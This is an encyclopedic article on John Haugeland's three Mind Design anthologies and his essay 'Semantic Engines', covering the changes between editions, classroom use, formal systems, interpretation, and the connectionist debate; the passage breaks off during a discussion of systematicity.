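# John Haugeland's "Mind Design" Anthologies and the Essay "Semantic Engines"

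## The two anthologies, their contents and their use in teaching

John Haugeland (1945–2010) was an American philosopher who edited two anthologies, *Mind Design* (1981) and *Mind Design II* (1997), on whether a mind is a kind of computer. His introduction to the first, "Semantic Engines" (1981), explains how a machine that responds only to the form of its symbols can still produce meaningful results. The second has a different introduction and mostly different papers. Two other philosophers, Craver and Klein (2023), updated the collection again in *Mind Design III*.

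Haugeland, who edited both anthologies, earned a degree in physics from Harvey Mudd College in 1966 and a doctorate in philosophy from Berkeley in 1976. One of his mentors at Berkeley was Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of artificial intelligence who thought the computer model of the mind was wrong. Haugeland taught at the University of Pittsburgh from 1974 and at the University of Chicago from 1999. At a conference in his honour shortly before he died, his colleague James Conant singled out his work on the philosophical implications of artificial intelligence and on Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher from whom Dreyfus drew much of his case against artificial intelligence, according to *John Haugeland, scholar and former philosophy department chair, 1945–2010* (UChicago News, 2010).

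"Mind design" is Haugeland's own phrase. According to Varol Akman's 1998 review of *Mind Design II*, Haugeland defines it as the attempt to understand the mind in terms of its design. An engineer could study how a clock keeps time by asking what parts would do the job and how they would have to fit together, then building the thing and seeing whether it runs. Applying the same method to remembering or reasoning makes artificial intelligence a way of doing psychology.

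### Four terms

Almost every paper in the books relies on a distinction between syntax and semantics. The *syntax* of a set of symbols is their form and the rules for moving or changing them, regardless of what they mean. Haugeland gives an example from school algebra. If the same term is added on both sides of an equation, you may cancel it, and you can do so by looking only at the marks, without knowing what the letters stand for.

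*Semantics* concerns what symbols mean, and so whether they are true or false. The sentence "The capital of Illinois is Chicago" is grammatical but false. Its falsity depends on what "Illinois" and "Chicago" stand for and on the fact that the capital is Springfield, so you can't tell from the letters alone that it is false.

Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean being about something, which has little to do with intending to do something. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out that a belief can be about an iceberg, but an iceberg is not about anything. Some things have only *derivative* intentionality. Smoke signals, for example, are about an approaching enemy because the people who send them mean them that way. A thing that is about something in its own right has *original* intentionality, and whether a computer could ever have it is one of the main disputes in the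 books.

Haugeland coined the term *GOFAI*, short for "good old-fashioned AI", in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* for the view that intelligence is reasoning by manipulating internal symbols. A classic chess program, for example, stores the position as symbols, generates the legal moves, and picks one using rules of thumb such as "never trade your queen for a pawn". Akman reports that by 1997 Haugeland was using *NFAI*, for "new-fangled AI", to mean any scientific attempt at mind design that is not GOFAI.

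### The 1981 book

Haugeland conceived the first *Mind Design* as a sequel to *Minds and Machines*, a collection that the philosopher Alan Ross Anderson edited in 1964. In his acknowledgements, which Akman reprints, Haugeland says that all the essays postdate Anderson's book, that he suspects most of them owe something to it, and that he has duplicated none of its contents. The 1981 book therefore omits Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the usual starting point for the subject, because Anderson had already reprinted it.

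The book contains twelve papers besides the introduction. Four are by people who were trying to make the research programme work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon contributed their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. It presents their *physical symbol system hypothesis*, that a physical system that stores and transforms symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. "Sufficient" means that such a system can be intelligent if it is organised in the right way. "Necessary" means that anything intelligent, including a person, will turn out to be such a system, which is a strong claim. Marvin Minsky proposed that knowledge comes in "frames", stored outlines of familiar situations whose blanks hold standard assumptions until something contradicts them. David Marr, who worked on vision, wanted researchers to say exactly what a process computes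 before they argued about how it does so. The fourth paper, by Zenon Pylyshyn, discusses how the study of artificial intelligence relates to the study of human intelligence.

The book also includes four critics. Drew McDermott was an AI researcher, and his "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" sharply criticizes his own field. Among other things, he complained that programmers gave their routines names like "understand" and then treated the name as an achievement. The other three critics wrote from outside the field. Dreyfus's chapter comes from the introduction to the 1979 edition of his book *What Computers Can't Do*. It goes through the prominent AI work of the 1970s, including Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which conversed about a tabletop of toy blocks, and Minsky's frames. John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" is the source of the Chinese Room, a thought experiment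 against the idea that running the right program is enough for understanding. Haugeland's "The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism" gives his own assessment of how believable the computational approach is. His other piece in the book explains the approach on behalf of its supporters.

The last four papers are the kind of philosophy of mind that the research programme either relied on or had to answer. Hilary Putnam wrote about whether psychology reduces to more basic sciences. Daniel Dennett's "Intentional Systems" is about treating a thing as having beliefs and desires to predict what it will do. Jerry Fodor argued that psychology should deal with mental representations only in terms of their form, which makes his paper the closest in spirit to "Semantic Engines". Donald Davidson held that there are no such things as minds, though people do have mental properties.

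The grouping is a little rough. Fodor was as committed to the computational programme as anybody in the first group, and he is among the philosophers only because he defended it with arguments and built no programs. But the proportions are about right. A third of the papers in this introduction to mind design, including the editor's, cast doubt on its leading practitioners' approach.

### What changed in 1997 and 2023

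Haugeland kept four papers for the second edition, those by Newell and Simon, Minsky, Dreyfus, and Searle. According to Penguin Random House, which distributes the book, he added Turing's paper and eleven more recent pieces. A new introduction, "What Is Mind Design?", replaced "Semantic Engines".

The second anthology dropped nine of the thirteen original chapters. Akman thought the change less drastic than it looks, because several authors returned with other work. Dennett's "True Believers" replaced his "Intentional Systems", and Fodor and Pylyshyn returned as co-authors. Only Marr, McDermott, Putnam and Davidson were left out entirely, and Akman regretted the loss of the last two.

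The larger change is in subject. Seven consecutive chapters of the 1997 book are about connectionism, the modelling of minds as networks of simple units joined by weighted connections, and they include attacks as well as defences. One of the last two chapters is by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who describes machines that work without internal models of the world. The other is by Timothy van Gelder, a former doctoral student of Haugeland's, who presents cognition as continuous change in coupled variables and denies that it is computation.

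For the third edition, Craver and Klein reorganised the anthology into six thematic parts and added chapters on deep neural networks, reinforcement learning and causal learning, along with a part on neuroscience. They kept seven of the sixteen chapters from the 1997 edition. The table lists every author who appears in more than one edition.

| Author | 1981 | 1997 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newell and Simon | Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry | same paper | same paper |
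| Searle | Minds, Brains, and Programs | same paper | same paper |
| Minsky | A Framework for Representing Knowledge | same paper | – |
| Dreyfus | From Micro-Worlds to Knowledge Representation | same paper | – |
| Haugeland (introduction) | Semantic Engines | What Is Mind Design? | What Is Mind Design? (now chapter 2) |
| Haugeland (other) | The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism | – | Mind Embodied and Embedded |
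| Dennett | Intentional Systems | True Believers | True Believers |
| Fodor | Methodological Solipsism | Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture (with Pylyshyn) | Central Systems |
| Pylyshyn | Complexity and the Study of Artificial and Human Intelligence | Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture (with Fodor) | – |
| Marr | Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View | – | Vision |
| Turing | – | Computing Machinery and Intelligence | same paper |
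| Rumelhart | – | The Architecture of Mind | same paper |
| Brooks | – | Intelligence without Representation | same paper |
| Clark | – | The Presence of a Symbol | Whatever Next? |

Only two papers have been in all three books, Searle's and Newell and Simon's. The latter stayed although Akman had singled it out in 1998 as the chapter *Mind Design II* could most easily do without, because every modern AI textbook already covered its contents. Of the seven chapters on the connectionist debate, only David Rumelhart's is in *Mind Design III*. Dreyfus is gone as well. "Semantic Engines" was not restored, so a reader who wants Haugeland's best-known explanation of how computers handle meaning has to find a copy of the 1981 book or a reprint.

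### Reviews and classroom use

The anthologies were intended for students from the start. The publisher's description of *Mind Design* lists the courses it was meant for: philosophy of psychology, of mind and of science, basics of cognitive science, issues in artificial intelligence, and popular general-interest courses such as "Minds and Machines" and "Computers and Society". Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to the study of the mind, reviewed the book for *New Scientist* in January 1982. The press reprinted the book in 1985 and 1988, according to a library record at Nantes, so it evidently kept selling.

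Akman, a computer scientist writing for other AI researchers, called the first book a classic and recommended the second for courses on AI and philosophy, "particularly at the graduate level". He liked that most of the second book's papers assume little specialised background, and he thought it cheap for its size, at $19.50 in paperback. (The third edition lists at $80.) His main complaint was that the emphasis on connectionism and related approaches was heavy, "even biased", and he regretted that Haugeland had printed Fodor and Pylyshyn's long critique of connectionism only in a much shortened form. He welcomed criticism of AI itself, counting Dreyfus's book among his favourites and wishing the field had more philosophers of Searle's calibre to challenge it. He also complained that the book, which was 476 pages long and meant for study, had no index of names or subjects.

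"Semantic Engines" has also been taught and reprinted separately from the anthology. Course readings at California State University, Long Beach, include a somewhat shortened text of the essay. A course page at the University at Buffalo, apparently from autumn 2001, lists the whole essay, pages 1 to 34. In Seoul in 2005, Lee Dong-ju (이동주) presented it to a class on artificial intelligence in fifteen slides that follow its nine sections in order. At least one later anthology in the philosophy of mind reprints it in the part on artificial intelligence, according to the contents listed by TextbookRush. The phrase also appears in John Heil's textbook *Philosophy of Mind: A Contemporary Introduction*, which has sections called "Semantic Engines" and "Minds as Semantic Engines" shortly before the one on the Chinese Room.

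Course listings like these are evidence that particular teachers used a text. The number of other teachers who did is unknown, because most syllabuses are never posted publicly online and nobody seems to have counted the ones that are.

Craver and Klein made the teaching purpose more explicit in the third edition, where each of the six parts opens with a new introduction that includes suggestions for coursework and further reading. Furkan Yazıcı (2024) reviewed *Mind Design III* in *Teaching Philosophy*. One intermediate-level philosophy course on computing uses the anthology as one of its three main books. The course assigns seven chapters, including those by Turing, Searle and Margaret Boden, who replies to Searle, but neither of Haugeland's two.

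The older edition is also still in use. For a seminar at Tübingen in the summer of 2025, *Topics in the Philosophy of AI* (Genin and Wong, 2025) used two readings from *Mind Design II*, the Dreyfus chapter and Dennett's "True Believers". It cited Searle and Turing from the original journals, although both papers are in *Mind Design II*. This is a sensible way to use an ageing anthology, because the famous papers are easy to find elsewhere and the book is still useful for the rest. The reading list also included recent work on language models, alongside a chapter that Craver and Klein had dropped two years earlier.

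Allen's (2025) course at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that autumn, *Philosophy of Computing and AI*, had no textbook, but its additional readings included one chapter of *Mind Design III*, Corey Maley's on analog computation. Berkich's (2025) course in Texas, *Minds and Machines*, used Haugeland's vocabulary, though it may not have assigned his books. It spent one session on GOFAI and the next two on NFAI, the last of these on the rise of neural networks.

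## How "Semantic Engines" explains meaning in a machine

"Semantic Engines" begins with Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who wrote in 1651 that reasoning is only reckoning, meaning calculation. Haugeland asks why three hundred years passed before anyone did much with this idea. He answers that three philosophical problems prevented it, and that the computer seemed to remove all three at once. He raises his own doubts only in the last pages.

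### Three old problems

René Descartes, a contemporary of Hobbes, held that minds, which have thoughts and feelings, are a different kind of substance from bodies, which have shapes and motions. Yet minds and bodies seem to affect each other. If you decide to raise your arm, it goes up. But physics explains the motion of bodies entirely by their interactions with other bodies, which leaves no role for the decision. Anyone who follows Descartes and still insists that the decision moved the arm has to say that minds break the laws of physics, which few philosophers or scientists are willing to accept.

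Meaning raises a different problem. Thinking follows rules of inference, but people have to work at being reasonable and often fail, whereas a planet follows the law of gravity automatically. Whether a rule applies to a thought also depends on what the thought means, so it seems that somebody inside your head must understand your thoughts to apply the rules. This *homunculus*, or little person, would have to think as well, and nobody has explained how it does that.

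Thoughts also pose a problem of evidence, because nobody can observe them and you can invent any number of beliefs and desires to explain whatever a person does. Behaviourists, the psychologists who wanted to study only behaviour, concluded that science should leave thoughts out. Haugeland sees why, but he thinks that without referring to thoughts, psychologists couldn't describe most of what people do, let alone explain it.

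A chess computer raises none of these difficulties. Nobody supposes it has an immaterial soul, yet its decisions change what appears on a screen without breaking any physical law. It follows the rules of chess, along with rules of thumb for picking good moves, and there is no little player inside who understands them. There also seems to be a definite fact about which reasoning it went through before a given move. Haugeland asks why people should be philosophically puzzling if chess computers are not, and suggests that perhaps people just are computers.

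Comparing people with chess computers helps least with the problem of evidence. You can find out how a chess computer reasoned by reading its program, but nobody has the program for a person. Still, the computer is an example of hidden reasoning that a theory can get right or wrong, and behaviourists had doubted that such reasoning could exist.

### Formal systems

Haugeland defines a computer as an *automatic formal system*. A formal system is like a game in which you move tokens by rules. You define one by specifying the tokens, the starting position, and which moves are legal in each position.

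His example is peg solitaire. The board has 33 holes in the shape of a cross, with a peg in every hole except the centre one. The only legal move is to jump a peg over its neighbour into an empty hole and take away the peg you jumped over. You win if you end up with a single peg, in the centre.

All formal systems are *digital*, which in the essay means that they have three properties. They are self-contained, so neither the weather nor the colour of the pegs affects a peg game. They are perfectly definite, so a peg is either in a hole or not, and nobody has to make a judgment call. And they are finitely checkable, so you can find out whether a move is legal by checking a finite number of things. This is trivial for pegs but not for algebra, which has an unlimited number of formulas. Algebra is still finitely checkable because every formula is an arrangement of a few basic symbols, so one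 rule about arrangements can cover infinitely many formulas.

Definiteness matters more as a system gets bigger. Haugeland imagines a poker game in which the players bet tablespoons of coloured sand instead of chips, with blue worth 100, red 10 and white 1. Players using chips can bet exactly 613, but if they can measure sand only to within 2 per cent, the error in the six blue spoonfuls is about 12. That is four times the value of the three white ones, so there is no point in adding the white sand.

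Haugeland narrowed the word "digital" in his 1985 book. According to the extracts in *Some quotes from John Haugeland's 'Artificial Intelligence'*, he defines a digital system as a set of techniques for producing tokens and identifying them again, where the techniques are reliable and can succeed perfectly. The requirement that a finite player can play the game is separate.

Because only the rules matter, two games that look nothing alike can be the same game. Take two baskets and 33 dominoes, each with a letter and a number on it. Every domino starts in the first basket except D4, which starts in the second, and the aim is to reverse this. A move takes three dominoes in sequence, such as D2, D3 and D4, and switches each to the other basket. It is legal if the middle domino and one of its neighbours are in the first basket and the other neighbour is in the second. This sounds like a new and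 rather tedious game until you lay the dominoes out:

```
      A3 A4 A5
      B3 B4 B5
C1 C2 C3 C4 C5 C6 C7
D1 D2 D3 D4 D5 D6 D7
E1 E2 E3 E4 E5 E6 E7
      F3 F4 F5
      G3 G4 G5
```

The game is peg solitaire, with a domino in the first basket corresponding to a peg in a hole and a domino in the second to an empty hole. Switching D2, D3 and D4 at the start is the same as jumping the peg in D2 over D3 into the centre. Haugeland calls two such systems *formally equivalent*. Each position in one corresponds to a unique position in the other, the starting positions correspond, and whenever you can get from one position to another in one system, you can get between the corresponding positions in the other. For cognitive science, formal equivalence makes it possible for a brain and a piece of electronics to be the same system.

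### Machines that play by themselves

An automatic formal system is a physical device that moves the tokens itself, like a chess set that plays without players. The mathematician Alan Turing worked out in the 1930s how simple such a device can be. In Haugeland's slightly generalised version, a *Turing machine* has an unlimited number of storage bins, each holding one token, a finite number of execution units, each with its own rule, and an indicator. The indicator picks out one unit, one bin as input and one bin as output. At each step, the active unit checks the token in the input bin, puts the token its rule requires in the output bin, and resets the indicator for the next step.

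For any automatic formal system, there is almost certainly a Turing machine that can imitate it. This claim is called Church's thesis, after the logician Alonzo Church. Nobody can prove it in general, partly because "automatic formal system" is not a precise idea, but it holds for every well-defined kind that anyone has examined. Turing did prove that there are *universal* machines, which can imitate any other Turing machine when given the right program. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with limited memory.

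One physical object can therefore be several machines at once. The same box is a particular manufacturer's hardware, a machine that runs the programming language LISP, and a chess player, depending on the level of description. Haugeland thinks it is foolish to say that a computer "really" only shuffles ones and zeros. That description is true at one level, but people are usually interested in a different one.

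Haugeland doesn't think that computers can simulate everything. Simulation works when a few equations capture what matters, as with the light falling on an architect's model. It is hopeless for a laboratory rat given unusual drugs, where billions of interactions might matter. He rejects the reply that simulation must be possible in principle because a rat is only atoms and atoms obey known equations, calling this principle "utterly out to lunch".

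An automatic device has to do something definite at each step, but most interesting games leave several legal moves open. The designer therefore has to add a second part that chooses among them, and Haugeland calls designing this part the *control problem*. In chess, amateurs and world champions can both list the legal moves in a position, and they differ only in how well they choose among them.

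Could a machine simply look at every possible continuation? Haugeland assumes an average of 31.6 legal moves per turn. A full move, with one turn for each side, then gives 31.6 × 31.6, or about 1,000 combinations. Five full moves give 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, and a typical game of forty moves gives 10¹²⁰. Fewer than 10¹⁸ seconds have passed since the universe began. The figures were not new. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, had also arrived at 10¹²⁰, and calculated that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (It would actually need about 10¹⁰⁶.)

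If the machine considers only three moves at each turn, five full moves give 3¹⁰, or 59,049 combinations, which even a 1981 computer could handle. Haugeland therefore expected programmers to concentrate on picking out the relevant moves. No practical method does this infallibly, because a brilliant move can look terrible. Programmers instead use a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that usually works, rather than an *algorithm*, which guarantees its result. A chess computer can follow its heuristics without error and still lose, so even a computer that is working properly can make mistakes.

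Haugeland turned out to be partly right about chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on very deep search and handcrafted rules for evaluating positions, as *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) recounts. AlphaZero, a later program that learned by playing against itself, was closer to what Haugeland had in mind. It beat the rival program Stockfish while searching 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). But a trained neural network directed it to the promising moves, rather than handwritten rules of thumb.

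### The slogan and its conditions

Nothing in peg solitaire means anything. A formal system's tokens gain meaning when somebody gives the system an *interpretation*, a systematic specification of what all its tokens stand for. The tokens then have what Haugeland calls two lives, as counters in a game and as symbols that describe the world. The question is how the way the tokens are moved can fit what they mean when the rules of the game don't depend on meaning.

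Logic and mathematics provide the clearest answer. In one kind of system, a position is a list of sentences and a move adds a sentence to the list. The starting sentences are the *axioms*, and any sentence you can reach is a *theorem*. A rule is *truth-preserving* if it never lets you add a false sentence to a list of true sentences. If the axioms are true under the interpretation and every rule is truth-preserving, then every theorem is true.

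The proof is by induction on the number of moves. Before the first move, the list contains only axioms, which are true. Suppose that everything on the list is true after *n* moves. The next move adds one sentence, which is also true because the rule is truth-preserving. So everything on the list is true after *n* + 1 moves, and you will never reach a falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* uses this kind of argument to show that the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some" never leads from truths to a falsehood. Most of the work is checking that each rule preserves truth. For example, the rule that lets you write "P and Q" once you have both P and Q preserves truth because "P and Q" is true whenever both its parts are.

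This is what Haugeland means by "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". People often quote the slogan without its conditions, but it is false without them. Suppose a rule lets you go from *a* × *c* = *b* × *c* to *a* = *b*. It works as a rule for moving marks around, but it takes you from 2 × 0 = 3 × 0, which is true, to 2 = 3, which is false. You have to know what "0" and "×" mean to see what is wrong with it. So somebody has to attend to the semantics, but only once for each rule.

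An automatic formal system follows its rules by responding only to the form of its tokens. If its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, it will still produce only truths. Haugeland calls an automatic formal system whose semantics takes care of itself in this way a *semantic engine*. He took the term from Dennett, who uses it differently, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* points out. The semantic engine is also Haugeland's answer to the homunculus problem, because its rules respect the meanings of the symbols without anything inside the machine having to understand them.

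The guarantee does not include the converse, that every true sentence is a theorem. The converse holds for some systems, such as the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, but Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that it fails for ordinary arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system in which you can do a certain amount of arithmetic has sentences that you can neither prove nor disprove in it. Either such a sentence or its negation is true, so the system leaves out a truth. You can add that truth as a new axiom, but the larger system will have gaps of its own. In a note, Haugeland reports that most people think this makes no difference to cognitive science, and he mentions J. R. Lucas as a possible dissenter. It makes no difference to the slogan, which requires only that what the machine produces be true.

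### Finding the right interpretation

Mathematicians normally know what their symbols mean before they write down any rules. Haugeland next imagines the opposite situation. You come across a machine that prints strings of familiar symbols, such as "= 5 = 1 ÷", and you have to work out what they mean, if anything. Read in the ordinary way they are gibberish, or "arithmetic salad". But the symbols might be in a kind of code. There are fifteen of them, so there are 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, ways of sharing out the fifteen ordinary meanings among them. Haugeland tries two:

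| Symbol | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | + | − | × | ÷ | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scheme | = | + | − | × | ÷ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Second scheme | = | ÷ | × | − | + | 0 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The machine's six strings then read as follows:

| Output | First scheme | Second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| = 5 = 1 ÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
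| 7 1 ÷ 9 2 × | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| = ÷ 3 − 1 − 8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| = 6 1 = 0 4 0 | 90 = 94 × 4 | 10 = 16 − 6 |
| + 1 − 5 9 4 0 | 5 = 6 ÷ 3 × 4 | 5 = 4 + 7 − 6 |
| 8 4 − 1 × 5 = | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

The first scheme produces what look like equations, but they are all false, whereas those produced by the second are all true. (Haugeland prints "94 × 40" in the fourth line of the first scheme, but his key gives "94 × 4".)

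Almost everyone will prefer the second scheme, and Haugeland asks what justifies the preference. Part of the answer is that the second scheme lets you predict what the machine will print. Suppose it has printed "7401" and has one symbol to go. Under the second scheme this reads "9 − 6 =", so the last symbol should be "×", which stands for three. Under the first it reads "1 × 4 =", which doesn't help you predict the last symbol, because the results under that scheme are randomly false. You can also use the second scheme to learn something about numbers from what the machine prints. So there is a real connection between the symbols and arithmetic, and the person who found the code did not just imagine it.

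For Haugeland, the more important point is that interpreting something means making sense of it. A machine that gets a sum wrong now and then is making mistakes in arithmetic, but if it gets every sum wildly wrong, we have no reason to think it is doing arithmetic at all.

The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems*, a page of course material, has a similar puzzle, also from Haugeland. It uses fourteen letters, so there are about 87 billion possible schemes. In its solution, the string "bkfnb" means 3 + 6/3, and the machine appends "b", which means 3. The usual order of operations gives 5, but working from left to right, as a cheap pocket calculator does, gives 3. An interpretation therefore has to cover how symbols combine as well as what each one stands for.

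### Where the guarantee stops

Truth is a good enough test of an interpretation in arithmetic, but not in conversation. Questions, commands and jokes are neither true nor false, and even a speaker making statements has to stick to the point and say something worth saying. Haugeland therefore uses a looser test, in which an interpretation is acceptable if the system's outputs consistently make reasonable sense given its inputs and its other outputs. He admits that he knows of no satisfactory account of what making sense is, and offers some rough conditions instead.

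One test of a translation is rationality. Under the translation, the system should draw obvious conclusions from what it already has and tend to get rid of contradictions. Another test is reliable contact with the world, through devices that serve as eyes and hands. If the system regularly responds to a passing rabbit with a token translated as "Lo, a flaming giraffe", the translation is suspect.

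A system that converses also has to be cooperative. If you ask it for the capital of Illinois, "Springfield" and "I don't know" are both sensible replies. "Chicago" is false, but it makes far more sense than an irrelevant truth such as 2 + 7 = 9. What the system says also has to fit the occasion. You can't properly propose marriage to your spouse or offer to sell somebody Mars. A few such lapses are merely silly, but if they never stop, the interpretation has failed.

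Arithmetic has rules that reliably preserve truth, but nobody knows of any rules that preserve making sense. Haugeland suggests "nonasininity-preservation, perhaps?" as a name for what such rules would have to do, and says the problem is one of the deepest challenges cognitive science must face.

He then uses the looser test to define the basic idea of cognitive science, that intelligent beings are semantic engines. A semantic engine is an automatic formal system with an interpretation under which it consistently makes sense. People would be semantic engines, and so would intelligent computers, if there ever are any. Since a universal machine can imitate any formal system, a computer with the right program could imitate any semantic engine, reproducing its meaning along with its formal behaviour.

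That last step is reasonable, because an interpretation that makes sense of one system will also make sense of another that produces corresponding tokens in corresponding circumstances. But the step assumes that there is a right program, and outside mathematics the slogan doesn't help in finding it.

### Fodor's formality condition

Jerry Fodor's paper in Haugeland's 1981 volume applies the same idea to psychology. Fodor starts from the view that to think something is to be related to a mental representation of it. He adds a stronger claim, the *formality condition*, which holds that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of representations, and not to what they refer to or whether they are true. It follows that two thoughts can differ in content only if their representations differ in form.

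Haugeland's main argument is that we need mental representations to explain behaviour. Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, who is his mother. He courts her if he thinks of her as "Jocasta", but not if he thinks of her as "my mother". She is the same woman either way, so what he does depends on the representation in his head.

The condition has some odd consequences, which Fodor accepts. Knowledge depends on truth, since you can't know something false, so there can be no psychology of knowledge, only of belief. He also discusses SHRDLU, Winograd's program that conversed about toy blocks, which he describes as "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". The blocks didn't exist. Winograd had arranged the computer's memory as it would have been if they did, so all the program's beliefs were false, but this made no difference to how it ran.

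Fodor concedes that form does not settle everything about content. If Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill", their representations may be exactly alike, but one thought can be true and the other false. Unlike a letter in algebra, which keeps its value throughout a calculation, "I" refers to whoever is thinking it.

Haugeland counts reliable contact with the world as part of what makes an interpretation acceptable. Fodor agrees that such contact probably fixes what thoughts are about, but doubts that psychologists will ever have a science of it. To explain what connects a thought about salt to salt, they would need a scientific description of salt, which is chemists' work. The same goes for everything else people think about, so psychologists would have to wait until all the other sciences had finished.

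## The connectionist and dynamical readings of the 1997 edition

In 1981 Haugeland presented the semantic engine as the basic idea of cognitive science as a whole. "What Is Mind Design?", his introduction to the 1997 book (dated 1996), presents it as the basic idea of GOFAI only, and GOFAI as one approach among several.

Haugeland demoted GOFAI because its programs were good at chess and other tasks that people find hard, but bad at common sense, learning and recognising patterns, which people find easy. To give a program common sense, someone had to write down an enormous number of facts, and the program then had to find the few that were relevant. It learned little by itself because its programmers had already fixed the symbols it could use to represent anything new. Pattern recognition was difficult to program because people can recognise a friend in bad light without knowing what rule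 they are following, so a programmer doesn't know what rule to write down.

### Why a network has no tokens to translate

The best-known alternative was connectionism. Haugeland argues that a connectionist network is not an automatic formal system, even though researchers usually run their networks on ordinary computers, which are. The computer only simulates the network, just as it can simulate the weather, which nobody thinks is a formal system.

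The comparison is imperfect, because a simulated storm doesn't get anybody wet, whereas a simulated network that sorts photographs really does sort them. But Haugeland needs only the narrower point that the computer's tokens stand for facts about the network, such as the connection between two units having a strength of 0.7. If the program does its arithmetic correctly, the semantics takes care of itself, and the results are truths about the network, not about the faces in the photographs.

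So the slogan does not apply to the network itself, which has no tokens to interpret, only quantities that rise and fall. If the network has beliefs, you have to attribute them to the whole system based on its behavior.

Dennett's "True Believers" distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, you work it out from the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, you assume it will do what its designer built it to do, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at the time you set. From the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true.

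Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. Mrs Gardner answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians could make the same prediction only by calculating the paths of an astronomical number of particles, and the human's prediction would look like magic to them. Dennett concludes that the Martians would be missing a real pattern.

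As Akman puts it, a believer for Dennett is any system whose behaviour you can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. This makes it rather easy to be a believer. Akman mentions the computer scientist John McCarthy's suggestion that even a thermostat has three beliefs, that it is too hot, too cold or just right. Dennett does exclude some things, such as a lectern. You could correctly predict that a lectern won't move by saying it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but you already knew it wouldn't move, so the beliefs add nothing.

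The stance doesn't depend on what is inside the system, so it suits networks but doesn't explain how a network can behave like something with beliefs.

### How a network works and learns

In "The Architecture of Mind", first published in 1989, the psychologist David Rumelhart begins his case for connectionist models with the speed of the brain. Neurons take milliseconds to respond, and people can recognise a face or understand a word in about half a second, which leaves time for only about a hundred steps in a row. Few interesting computer programs finish in a hundred steps. He concludes that the brain must do many things at once, and he wants models that do the same.

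Each unit in such a model has a level of activity, which it passes to other units through connections. The receiving unit multiplies each input by the *weight* of the connection, which can be positive or negative, and adds up the results. Suppose that three inputs are 1, 0 and 1, and their weights are 0.5, 0.9 and −0.3. In the simplest kind of unit, the output is the sum:

(0.5 × 1) + (0.9 × 0) + (−0.3 × 1) = 0.2

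If the right output for these inputs is 1, the error is 0.8. A simple learning rule changes each weight by the error times the input times a small constant, here 0.25. The first and third weights go up by 0.25 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. The second stays the same, because its input was 0 and it played no part in the mistake. Repeating this gives:

| Corrections so far | Weights | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
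| 0 | 0.5, 0.9, −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.9, −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.85, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Nobody gave the unit a rule for the task. It gets better because each correction halves the error.

A single unit can't learn to switch on when either of two inputs is on but not when both are. Its threshold can't be negative, or it would switch on with no input. Each weight has to exceed the threshold, since either input alone must be enough. But then the two weights together also exceed it, so the unit switches on when both inputs are on. Adding a *hidden* unit between the inputs and the output solves this. The hidden unit detects when both inputs are on and has a strong negative connection to the output. Rumelhart had helped to popularise *backpropagation*, a method for training hidden units by working out how much each weight contributed to the final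 error.

Hidden units often respond to features that have no English name. Paul Smolensky, whose chapter follows among the book's papers on networks, thinks that thought is to be explained at this *subsymbolic* level, below words and concepts but above individual neurons. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), he described a network that answers questions about an electric circuit, such as how raising one resistance affects the current. Given a well-posed question and enough time to settle, the network always gives the answer that Ohm's law requires, although nobody has stored the law in it. Given contradictory questions or too little time, it gives partly right answers, which the law can't explain. Smolensky compares the symbolic rules to Newton's mechanics, which is very accurate for large objects but only approximates what quantum mechanics describes.

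If he is right, GOFAI studies a useful approximation to thinking.

### John loves Mary

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that networks leave out a property every mind has, which they call *systematicity*. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can also think that Mary loves John. Systematicity is found throughout thought and language. A tourist with a phrase book might be able to ask for the station without being able to say anything else with the same words, but nobody speaks their native language that way.

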